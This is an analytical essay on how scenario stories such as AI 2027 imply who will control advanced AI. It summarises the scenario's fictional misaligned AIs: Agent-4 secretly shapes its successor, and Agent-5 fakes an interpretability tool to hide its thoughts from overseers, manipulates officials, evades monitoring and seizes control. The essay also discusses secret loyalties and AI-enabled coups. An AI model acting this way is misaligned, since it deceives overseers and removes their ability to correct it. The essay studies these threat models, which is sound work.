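# What AI scenarios such as AI 2027 imply about who will control advanced AI

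## What is an AI scenario, and what does it mean to control AI in one?

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence could develop and what the consequences could be. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems overtake the people who built them. Other writers have published similar stories with different companies, dates and outcomes. Each writer has to decide whether the AI takes orders from a chief executive, a president, a committee or a foreign government, or no longer takes orders from anyone. These decisions may be evidence about who will control advanced AI, but how good that evidence is depends on the writer's purpose and on what one means by control.

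### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions from the literature and counted the words that recurred, to test futures scholars' decades-old complaint that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. They found a good deal of agreement. On their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, concerning outside forces that its users do not control. It normally belongs to a set of scenarios that differ from one another in some meaningful way.

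The definition doesn't specify the story's purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the field, sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a chosen target. The nearest equivalents among AI scenarios are forecasts of what will happen, warnings of what could happen, and recommendations of what should happen. The character who ends up in charge means something different in each. In a forecast, the writer thinks that character is likely to gain control, at least given the earlier steps. The writer of a warning may have chosen a ruler because the danger is grave or neglected, and may think that outcome fairly unlikely. In a recommendation, the people in charge are those the writer would accept, however likely they are to gain control.

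Scenarios can be chosen for reasons other than likelihood, as they were in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG. The team defined nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, such as whether one developer has a clear lead. It considered the possible combinations of answers (512 in principle), threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It dropped one combination, in which anyone can download powerful models and there is no large-scale misuse of them, because it judged the misuse cases more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The team did not think this combination unlikely, so anyone who read the set as a forecast would wrongly conclude that CFG expects such models to end in disaster.

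Some scenarios are recommendations, including some from the people behind *AI 2027*. Lawfare describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, as a policy recommendation that sets out a pathway to delaying superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, on a plan to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, with a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. An international arrangement in a recommendation shows what its authors want, but is little evidence of what they expect.

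The uses can overlap in one text. A writer may publish a sincere forecast to alarm people, so a reader has to look at how the writer chose the events as well as the tone.

### From several stories to one

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, refined scenario planning after the Second World War. Its purpose, according to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, was to let groups plan for an uncertain future. Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* contains a series of hypothetical wars, and according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he supplied casualty estimates and described how the survivors would live and rebuild. The word "scenario" came from theatre and film. Spaniol and Rowland recount that Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized creating a story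 more than forecasting. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener later defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events", and would not have called a prediction a scenario.

The oil company Shell took up scenario planning under Pierre Wack and Ted Newland. Their team told senior executives plausible stories about how the world around the company might develop, and to some extent envisioned the oil crises of the 1970s ahead of time. But according to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future. Wack's reason, given in *Scenarios* (1985), was that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s but failed more often from the early 1970s, sometimes on an unprecedented scale. Executives with several contrasting stories could prepare for each without assuming that any one of them would come true, so a story in this tradition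 can show someone winning without predicting that they will.

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), posted on 6 August 2021, broke with this approach by telling one story on one timeline. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on up to 2026. He offered the result as the most realistic account then within reach, meaning that he knew of no other that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible. It was still a loose forecast, since he admitted to making many things up and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

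Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that most stories are "written backwards", meaning that the author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. If a writer instead works forwards, one year at a time, then who holds power at the end is a result of the reasoning rather than its starting point. Outsiders can rarely check whether a writer has done this, and even one who sincerely avoids aiming at an ending may still have one in mind.

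In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo conceded that a fully fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. He values scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting because writing out the details can reveal plot holes in an idea, or show that a possibility once dismissed as crazy makes sense at each step.

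### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, uses what Kokotajlo calls a very similar method. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the small nonprofit that published it, the AI Futures Project. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; Romeo Dean, who works on forecasts of AI chips; and the blogger Scott Alexander. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the other four wrote the content of the scenario and its endings, and Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Alexander also declines credit for the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The choice of who takes power in the story therefore belongs mainly to Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean.

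The *AI 2027* team began with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started again, many times. According to *AI 2027*, the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. The project's page gives slightly different figures, with "more than a dozen" exercises behind the text and over 30 run in all.

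This tabletop exercise is a simulation game in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that surpasses the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most rounds end with the development of superintelligence, but they get there in different ways. In some, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some rounds and not in others. The exercises gave the authors a range of possible controllers to choose from when they wrote the story.

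*AI 2027* is a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". It also calls this task impossible, and it describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 the AIs in the story speed up AI research itself and past trends become a poor guide. Nearly every contest over who controls the AI falls in that later, less certain part.

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every later year a little less, with a long tail of possible dates stretching past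 the 2030s. The mode is then 2027, but the event will probably happen later, and the median is years after 2027. Lifland's median for an earlier milestone, an AI that surpasses the best programmers, was 2030.

AI 2027 splits in October 2027 into two endings, which answer different questions. The "race" ending, written first, follows what seemed most plausible to its authors, and AI systems end up in charge. The "slowdown" ending returns to the turning point and follows what would most likely keep humans in control instead. In that ending, a committee of company leaders and officials holds power. The committee is therefore part of a guess about how things might go if humans keep control. AI 2027 also warns that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions and is not a recommendation. It considers slowing down the better choice at the turning point but rejects many other decisions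 in both endings.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the Spec

*AI 2027* defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including science, programming, strategy, persuasion and politics. The last three are why control of such a system would matter so much. Whoever directed it would have better advice than any rival, and perhaps better weapons.

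Alignment is the degree to which an AI has the goals and principles that its developers intended. Developers cannot program these in directly. They train a large neural network, first to predict text and then to perform tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. If an answer that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one, training rewards both. Afterwards, developers can watch how the AI behaves and probe its internal workings. But a misaligned AI may behave well for a long time, and with the tools that AI 2027 describes, developers cannot determine whether the AI has the goals they intended.

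The Spec, short for model specification, is the document that describes how a company's AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI uses this name, while Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Most of a Spec deals with everyday conduct, such as refusing to help with scams. The passages relevant to power rank the people who may give the AI orders. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's Spec is vague about this ranking but seems to imply a chain of command that ends with the company's leadership. The trained AI may or may not follow its Spec.

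### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to give orders about an AI system. Effective control is the ability to determine what the system does, with or without that right. In ordinary organisations, people with formal authority usually have effective control too, though never completely. With advanced AI, they could have much less of it.

Suppose a president, as commander-in-chief, is entitled to command a military AI, but a few people at the company that built it have secretly trained it to obey them. For months the AI carries out the president's orders, because doing so earns trust and doesn't harm the group. When the president gives an order that would hurt the group, the AI stalls, files a false report or turns on the president. The president had formal authority throughout, but the group had effective control, which an observer could not have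 detected from titles and daily obedience alone.

*AI 2027* calls such hidden obedience "secret loyalties" and treats it as one route to a power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power outside legitimate limits. It also describes how someone could turn an official position into secret control. If the Spec tells the AI to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to build a successor that is secretly loyal to him or her alone. *AI 2027* says this would probably not even be illegal, so training the AI to respect the law might not prevent it. It does not present a power grab as inevitable, since developers could also train AIs to refuse orders to secretly change their successors' goals.

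Someone can have effective control of an AI without formal authority over it. Spies who steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, can use a copy they have no right to run. Conversely, if an AI pursues its own goals, human officials may all keep their titles even though their orders no longer determine what happens.

Formal authority still matters, especially when the people with effective control disagree. *AI 2027* argues that the US Congress could do little if the AIs deployed throughout government, industry and the military all opposed it. But if the committee that commands those AIs were split, neither faction could use them freely, and Congress could have real influence.

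Seven candidates for control recur in AI scenarios. In a single scenario, control may pass between several of them, or one may have the authority while another has control.

- The AI itself. It has no recognised right to rule, but in an AI takeover AI systems hold effective control and no humans do.
- A company head, who directs the staff that train the AI and may stand at the top of the Spec's chain of command.
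- A head of state, who commands the armed forces and may have emergency powers over private companies.
- A joint committee of executives and officials. Its control depends on whether any member can get the AI's help in secret.
- A legislature, which can make laws and demand testimony but often moves more slowly than the technology.
- A foreign government, with an AI of its own or a stolen one.
- Many actors at once, if several have AI of similar strength, or if access is so widespread that no one can dictate to the rest.

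## How can a story contain a ranking that its authors never state?

A reader who finishes a scenario knows which candidate won, and may conclude that the authors think this candidate is the most likely to control advanced AI. If the reader also ranks the other candidates by how close each came to winning, the result is an implicit ranking, which is an ordering of actors by likelihood that the reader infers and the authors have not stated. The ranking may match what the authors believe, or it may be a by-product of how they built the story. *AI 2027* can show how such a by-product arises, because its authors have explained some of their choices.

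### From an ending to a belief

The inference starts from who has effective control at the end of the story. Readers can get even this wrong if they go by job titles. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, leaders and managers go on doing their jobs as a charade, while the AI determines what happens.

For a story's outcome to be evidence of a ranking, the authors must also have chosen it because they thought it likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that the team tried to do this for the most important points, including the AI's misalignment and the government's involvement. To make the story concrete, the team also had to include many details it considered unlikely, such as the misaligned AI's particular goal, which Lifland recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. So the government's intervention in OpenBrain, the story's leading American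 company, is decent evidence of what the team expected. The 6–4 votes of the Oversight Committee, the joint body of company leaders and officials that then supervises OpenBrain, were presumably added only for concreteness.

A scenario can keep an assumption that its authors have come to doubt. Lifland told AXRP that work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its rivals, so the team gave OpenBrain a clear lead. As publication approached, they began to think that several companies might be close together, but they kept the lead because changing it would have affected the whole story. Lifland thinks a closer race would make concentrated power at least a bit less likely, because the companies could check one another, although a company with the government's favour could probably still crush the rest.

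An ending also depends on the events before it. A committee may be the most likely ruler if one American company is months ahead and the government has stepped in, without being the most likely ruler overall. The authors may not share a single view, either. Lifland says the members of the team put different probabilities on things going well in the slowdown ending.

Even if none of these problems arises, the reader learns only who ranks first. Authors can bring an actor within one vote of power to create suspense, even if they think someone who never appears is the more likely runner-up.

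### The likeliest path and the likeliest actor

Even honest authors can make another mistake in this inference. A path is a full sequence of events, and the modal path is the most likely one. The actor in control at the end of the modal path is not necessarily the actor most likely to gain control.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a joint committee can gain control by only one path, with a probability of 12%, while a company head can gain control by four paths, each at 5%. The remaining 68% is spread over many other paths and outcomes, and none of those paths reaches 5%.

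| Actor | Paths to control | Probability of each path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Company head | 4 | 5% | 20% |

If the forecaster writes up the single most likely path, the story ends with the committee in charge, even though the forecaster thinks the company head is more likely to end up in charge (20% against 12%). A reader who concluded from the ending that the committee was the more likely of the two would be wrong, although the forecaster had accurately described the most likely path.

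An actor can have several routes to power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a later story by a researcher working with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, lists some of them. A chief executive could secretly train the AI to be loyal, shape the Spec so that the AI ultimately answers to him or her, or keep privileged access to the most powerful models.

The modal path also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities. Suppose the forecaster splits the committee's path into three versions of 4% each, according to who chairs the committee. The most likely single path now leads to the company head, though the forecaster's beliefs about the two actors have not changed. The *AI 2027* team faced this problem with the AI's goals. It first decided that the AI would be misaligned, and only then picked a specific goal. If it had compared "aligned"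 with each specific misaligned goal, "aligned" might have been the most likely single option, even for a team that thought misalignment more likely than not.

Writers who work forwards, choosing the most likely next event each time, may not even find the most likely path overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government steps in with a probability of 60%, and that six outcomes are then equally likely, so each of those paths has a probability of 10%. If the government stays out (40%), the company head takes control by the same route nine times out of ten, so that path has a probability of 36%. A writer working forwards would have the government step in, because that is the more likely first event, and would end up with a 10% path instead of the 36% one.

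Lifland described a related problem to AXRP. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, he said, a writer who always picks the most likely version of each month will always leave it out. Over two years, its chance of happening at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, if the months are independent. The team tried to include enough surprises to avoid this, but he thinks it probably included too few. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response by one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls the scenario unrealistically smooth. It also concedes that there is no easy fix, since any particular upheaval the team added would have been unlikely.

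Some actors depend more than others on an upheaval to gain control of advanced AI. A coup or a secret change to an AI's training may be improbable in any given month, while contracts, votes and gradual reliance on an AI's advice are much more common. A writer who chooses the most likely next event will therefore tend to leave out actors who would seize power suddenly, unless the writer corrects for this.

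Kokotajlo's description of the scenario fits a modal path well. He told the Lawfare podcast that, of the many possible futures, it seemed the most likely to the team, but that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways.

### Gaining control, abusing it and doing harm

People who say that a scenario "ranks" its actors can mean at least three things. They may be ordering the actors by the probability of gaining control, by the probability of abusing control once they have it, or by expected harm, which is the probability of a harmful outcome multiplied by its severity. For an actor who does harm by abusing power, the quantities are related as follows:

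expected harm = P(gains control) × P(abuses it, given control) × severity

Ranking people or groups by their chance of gaining control, their chance of gaining and abusing it, or the expected harm can easily produce different orders. Suppose, for illustration, that a committee has a 30% chance of gaining control and a 10% chance of abusing it if it does, while a company head has a 10% chance of gaining control and a 50% chance of abusing it. The committee is more likely to gain control, but the company head is more likely to both gain control and abuse it (5% against 3%). If abuse by the committee would do twice as much damage, because the committee would also command the army, its expected harm would be 20% higher than the company head's.

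A scenario is mainly evidence about how likely someone is to gain control, because the authors have to explain step by step how it happens. They show what that actor does with control only once per ending. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few members of the Oversight Committee fantasise about taking over the world, but life turns out well for most people. AI Futures Project's *Summary* labels this outcome a committee "takeover", though one from which the world mostly benefits. The authors could have written this ending whether they expected nine in ten such committees to behave well or only one in three. The AI Futures Project also warns that anyone with total control over superintelligence could seize total power, but it gives no probability that they would.

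A story also shows only one of many possible levels of severity. The chief executive's takeover in the AI Futures Project story brings a personality cult, but also peace and prosperity. A note at the end says that such a dictatorship could go much worse, and mentions a more repressive police state and even genocide. Someone who cared mostly about expected harm might well write a scenario about an actor unlikely to gain control, if the consequences would be terrible enough. AI takeover is an obvious candidate, since it could kill everyone. AI 2027's authors, though, have said that they chose the race ending for its plausibility.

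### Which parts of a text are good evidence?

A feature of a story is strong evidence that its authors hold an unstated ranking if they would probably have written something else without that ranking in mind. Some features are much stronger evidence than others.

**Stated probabilities** are the strongest evidence, because the authors have committed themselves to a figure that readers would otherwise have to infer from the plot. The main danger is that readers will apply the figure too broadly. The *AI 2027* team's published guesses of 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator assume no AI takeover. If someone put the chance of avoiding AI takeover at one half, the top of that range would be 10% overall. Readers also can't use these figures to rank a chief executive against a president without a matching estimate for the president.

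Plain statements of likelihood in the authors' own voice are nearly as good as percentages. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that if AI is aligned, power will "by default" go to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. "By default" is vaguer than a percentage, but Alexander is clearly saying what he takes the scenario to predict, rather than speaking through a character.

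**Features that recur in every ending** may be ones that authors consider likely whatever else happens. In both endings of *AI 2027*, for instance, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal whose real terms Beijing doesn't know, and Congress never gains control of the AI. But the endings share every event up to October 2027, including OpenBrain's lead and the creation of the Oversight Committee, so these should count only once. Authors may also repeat an element because reusing a plot is much less work than inventing a new one. Recurrence would be stronger evidence if separate groups of players in the tabletop exercises kept arriving at the same ruler without being steered towards it.

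**Reasons in footnotes and side boxes** can show whether the authors think a step is likely or only needed it for the story. *AI 2027* has a footnote on why the misaligned AI doesn't escape from its datacentre. It says an escape is possible but not the most likely course, because the AI would risk detection for little benefit, and gives three reasons why this could be wrong. Because the footnote compares alternatives, it is some evidence of what the authors think is likely. Another footnote explains how the President can merge the rival American companies into OpenBrain if their leaders cooperate, accept token payments and don't sue. It doesn't show that the authors think such cooperation is more likely than a court battle.

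Authors may also come up with reasons after they have settled the plot. Lifland told AXRP that the team forecast the AI's goals first and then wrote the most likely candidate into the story. The forecasts of when AI would surpass human programmers and how fast it would improve afterwards mostly served to explain the team's reasoning, because changing the dates would have taken so much work. A reason is better evidence if it shaped the plot than if the authors added it afterwards.

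**Scenes in which an actor deliberates** are weaker evidence. They suggest that the authors think the actor's choices matter, but not necessarily that the authors expect the actor to win. A footnote in *AI 2027* gives the justifications that two would-be usurpers might use. A chief executive fears that the President will make the AIs loyal to him personally, while the President tells himself that nobody voted for the chief executive. Both seem to be serious contenders, but the footnote doesn't rank one above the other. China's General Secretary repeatedly weighs his options, but he doesn't gain control in either ending.

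The intended audience may also explain whose thoughts appear. According to Lifland, the team hoped to reach a wide audience and found that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Showing politicians and executives facing hard choices helps create that effect. The authors don't necessarily share these characters' arguments. For example, the Vice President in *AI 2027* says that Congress would be too slow to control the AI, but he says it as a candidate defending his administration during an election campaign.

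**Missing actors** are the weakest evidence of a ranking, because *AI 2027* has only two endings and the team had to leave out possibilities that it took seriously. For example, neither ending leaves a chief executive ruling alone. Yet the AI Futures Project story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls that outcome "all-too-plausible", and its author described the story in a repost as one of a few that seem roughly equally likely.

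Companies can also be missing because the authors avoided real names. *AI 2027* says it uses fictional companies, OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, to avoid singling out any existing firm. Readers therefore can't infer from their success whether the team would bet on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. MIRI's response objects to merging real companies into a fictional one, because the real ones differ in notable ways and are mostly close behind one another. An absence is more informative if the authors explain it. *AI 2027* mentions calls for an independent European AI effort and states that Europe's capabilities remain insufficient, so Europe's failure to win is probably a judgement rather than an oversight.

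### Hopeful endings and recommendations

Lifland told AXRP that the team added the slowdown ending to learn what success would look like, to avoid seeming too sure of disaster, and to appeal to more kinds of reader. None of these reasons requires the ending to be likely. In its response, MIRI calls the ending "an exercise in hope" and regards only the race ending as realistic. However, the Oversight Committee exists before the story splits, so its creation is part of the forecast. Its continued control of superintelligence does depend on the hopeful assumptions.

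Endings that authors tried and failed to write can also show which outcomes they find implausible. For a while, the AI 2027 team tried to write a slowdown in which humanity had more than two or three months to solve alignment. Lifland said they struggled to find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic and allowed more time. This suggests that the team found a long, safe slowdown hard to believe in, which readers could not have learned from the published ending.

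A recommendation is different again, because the authors choose its most important events because they consider them desirable. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and power is spread over many actors. The plan is a recommendation, but the authors say its effects are predictions. A reader can therefore infer that they expect power to be widely spread if governments adopt the plan, but not that they expect governments to adopt it.

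The story is also meant as a test. The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds, and thinks that most AI policy proposals would fail this test. A proposal that passes has at least one believable route to success, though that route may still be very unlikely.

The best evidence in *AI 2040* of what its authors expect is in the introduction rather than the story. There, the AI Futures Project says it does not expect humans to keep effective control as AIs become superintelligent if the race continues. It adds that even if companies did align their AIs, a tiny group or a single person would effectively control the only army of superintelligences for some months. Anyone who read only the story and took it as a forecast would conclude nearly the opposite.

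### Rules for reading a scenario

In practice, a reader who wants to know what a scenario implies about control can follow a few rules:

- At each step, note who has formal authority and who has effective control, and don't assume that they are the same.
- Keep track of who is speaking: a character, the narrator, the authors in a note, or one author in an interview. If none of them has stated an ordering, it is the reader's own inference.
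- Add up an actor's different routes to power before comparing actors, and compare categories of similar breadth.
- Quote a probability together with its conditions, such as "if there is no AI takeover".
- Count events that several endings share only once.
- Draw no conclusion from an actor's absence unless the authors explain it.
- Take a recommended arrangement as a sign of what the authors want and, at most, of what they expect if people follow their advice. In a forecast or a warning, don't take the outcome as something that they want.

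## Who holds power at each step of AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, control of the leading AI passes from a company's executives to a joint committee, and then either to the AI or to an enlarged committee. The President could intervene from early 2027 but holds back for most of that year. Congress, the courts, America's allies and the public mostly learn of decisions afterward.

### From the company to the committee

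In the scenario's account of late 2025, OpenBrain's leaders have both formal authority over the company's AI and effective control of it. Their American rivals are three to nine months behind, and the government relies on the company's word that its models will refuse malicious requests. In late 2026, the Department of Defense begins to hire OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. AI 2027 names a specific type of contract for concreteness, but a footnote expresses no confidence in that choice. The government later gains its place in OpenBrain's management by amending this contract.

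By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, an AI that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research, and keeps it in-house. Apart from Chinese spies, about 250 people know everything it can do. Of these, 200 work at the company, only 10 of them on alignment, and 50 are executive branch officials.

A month later OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". In a footnote, AI 2027 rules out Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. It also lists what OpenBrain could gain from a friendly White House: less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps steps to slow its competitors. The President receives a memo with options up to full nationalisation. His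 advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he lets the company keep control and only adds security requirements to its contract.

After China steals a copy of Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Everyone who works on the models now needs a security clearance, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions or their jobs because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. In July, rival American companies push for regulations that would slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

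Meanwhile, effective control has begun to move to the AI. By June 2027, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully. By September, 300,000 copies of a new system, Agent-4, are working at about 50 times human speed. AI 2027 compares the staff to a board of directors, which oversees a company without following its daily work. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. It is misaligned and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4 instead of following the Spec. Weaker AIs and tests of Agent-4's internal workings turn up circumstantial evidence of this. In a footnote, AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, in which case the company would have no warning to debate.

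In October a whistleblower gives the evidence to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House decides to tighten its control, partly because it fears that a private company is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts but backs down after intense employee protests. AI 2027 does not explain why the protests have so much influence four months after most of the staff stopped being useful. Instead of replacing the chief executive, the White House expands the defence contract to create the Oversight Committee, which puts several officials alongside the company's leaders.

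The committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Some researchers warn of an AI takeover. Their opponents call the evidence inconclusive and point out that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise that would add more safety training and monitoring but let work continue at almost full speed. According to the AI 2027 summary, the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

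The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. In October 2027 the committee can still shut the AI down, and the vote decides whether it will keep that ability.

### The race ending: the AI gains control without an office

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain revises the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. Humans then give the AI one power after another, though they could have refused nearly every time.

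In AI 2027, the AI first gains control over the design of its successor. Agent-4 does most of the work on Agent-5 and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027 and assigns Agent-4 to monitor it, along with two older systems that are too weak to understand it.

Agent-5 then keeps the Oversight Committee from seeing any findings that would make the members stop the project. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. The committee is "jubilant" and grants Agent-5 more autonomy. The four members who presumably voted to slow down play no further part in the story.

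By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favours between them. It could plausibly launch an open coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

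In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals agree to take humans out of the loop. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both peoples, but it serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. Leaders keep their titles and people see no sign of a seizure of power until 2030, when Consensus-1 kills the human population with biological weapons.

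AI 2027 says in an appendix that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, rather than almost magically persuasive. Agent-5 argues for what most of its listeners already want, since the committee has decided that things are probably fine and the generals want to beat China. The story depends more on these incentives than on Agent-5's eloquence. It would be much less plausible if an independent body with no stake in the race could inspect the AI.

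### The slowdown ending: the committee keeps control

In the other ending, the members vote 6–4 to slow down, moved by public pressure and their own fears. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and questions isolated copies until their stories contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so humans can notice if it plots against them. It multiplies the speed of AI research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

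OpenBrain therefore needs another way to stay ahead of China. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power ("compute") to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States as a whole has about 70%, but the rest is too scattered or too hard to secure.

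The rivals' leaders support this "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. They can bargain because they could otherwise make trouble. AI 2027 says in an earlier footnote that taking datacentres from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts the following rules:

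- The full committee must sign off on any change to the Spec.
- Orders from project leaders override orders from other people in the project, and orders that the committee formally approves override those of any individual leader.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs. Consumers' conversations are exempt, but consumers do not have access to the most powerful models.

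These rules protect the committee members from one another. If an executive ordered the AI to make its successor secretly loyal to him, the AI should refuse, and the President's staff could find the request in the logs. The rules protect everyone else much less, because members of Congress, judges and journalists have no access to the logs, and an aligned AI would follow a Spec that favoured the committee's own members if the whole committee approved it.

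AI 2027 also leaves the voting rules vague. If a simple majority can issue orders, the officials and a few friendly executives could command the AI against the wishes of the rest. If every member has a veto over the Spec, one person could prevent the others from handing authority to Congress.

Some of the members fantasise about taking over the world, but none tries it in 2027, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A plotter would also have to fool the alignment researchers, which is difficult while the AI reasons in English. This is less of an obstacle by February 2028, when humans can no longer fully follow the reasoning of OpenBrain's Safer-3, and AIs write most of the safety tests for its superintelligent successor, Safer-4.

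### Is the 2028 election fair?

By March 2028 Safer-3 could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the open logs prevent any committee member from using it in secret. Some members argue that the government should be able to ask it which policies people want. Others reply that the government's opponents should then be able to ask too. The committee decides to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle. It also expects that Congress, the courts and the public would object if the committee chose the next president.

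This decision is some evidence of restraint, since the committee includes the President and several of his allies, and his Vice President is trailing badly in the polls at the time. But equal help with speeches and strategy does not make the contest neutral, because the administration also governs with the AI's help. By September, a peace treaty with China has put the Vice President five points ahead. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. AI 2027 mentions in a footnote that nobody tells the public about these instructions.

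The opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, while the Vice President answers voters' questions about the committee without giving details. The Vice President wins the election easily, so AI 2027 never shows whether the committee would have accepted a president who wanted to take the AI away from it.

### Power grabs, and who rules afterwards

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes a side box describing two ways to turn control of AI into control of a country. The easier to imagine is a military coup. Once armies of drones and robots are stronger than human soldiers, whoever commands the AIs that pilot them no longer needs soldiers who are willing to fight. The other way is political. A leader could replace subordinates with loyal AIs and get excellent advice on alliances and campaigns, while denying competitors such advice or secretly sabotaging it. Elections might continue,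 with the AIs faking the results or manipulating opinion so well that they don't need to. In both cases the new ruler would no longer depend on human supporters, who have often been able to desert or overthrow dictators.

The side box also lists defences. Developers could train AIs to follow the law, and to sit out a constitutional crisis if the law is unclear. They could publish the principles by which AIs give political advice, share capabilities among many people, and allow the most dangerous uses only while many humans are watching. The committee adopts some of these defences by keeping open logs and giving the parties equal access. The undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment conflict with openness about how AIs influence people. AI 2027 expects some powerful people to resist such measures and describes the outcome of that struggle as unknown.

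AI 2027 returns to the question of who holds power in a closing passage, "So who rules the future?" The committee has the hard power in 2028 but interferes little with democratic politics, and AI 2027 argues that this cannot last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand that it return this power to democratic institutions. A footnote gives one reason, which is that AI is now so cheap that citizens could use it to investigate who runs their country. AI 2027 would count permanently denying them honest AIs as subverting democracy. The committee must therefore either surrender its power or use the AI to keep it.

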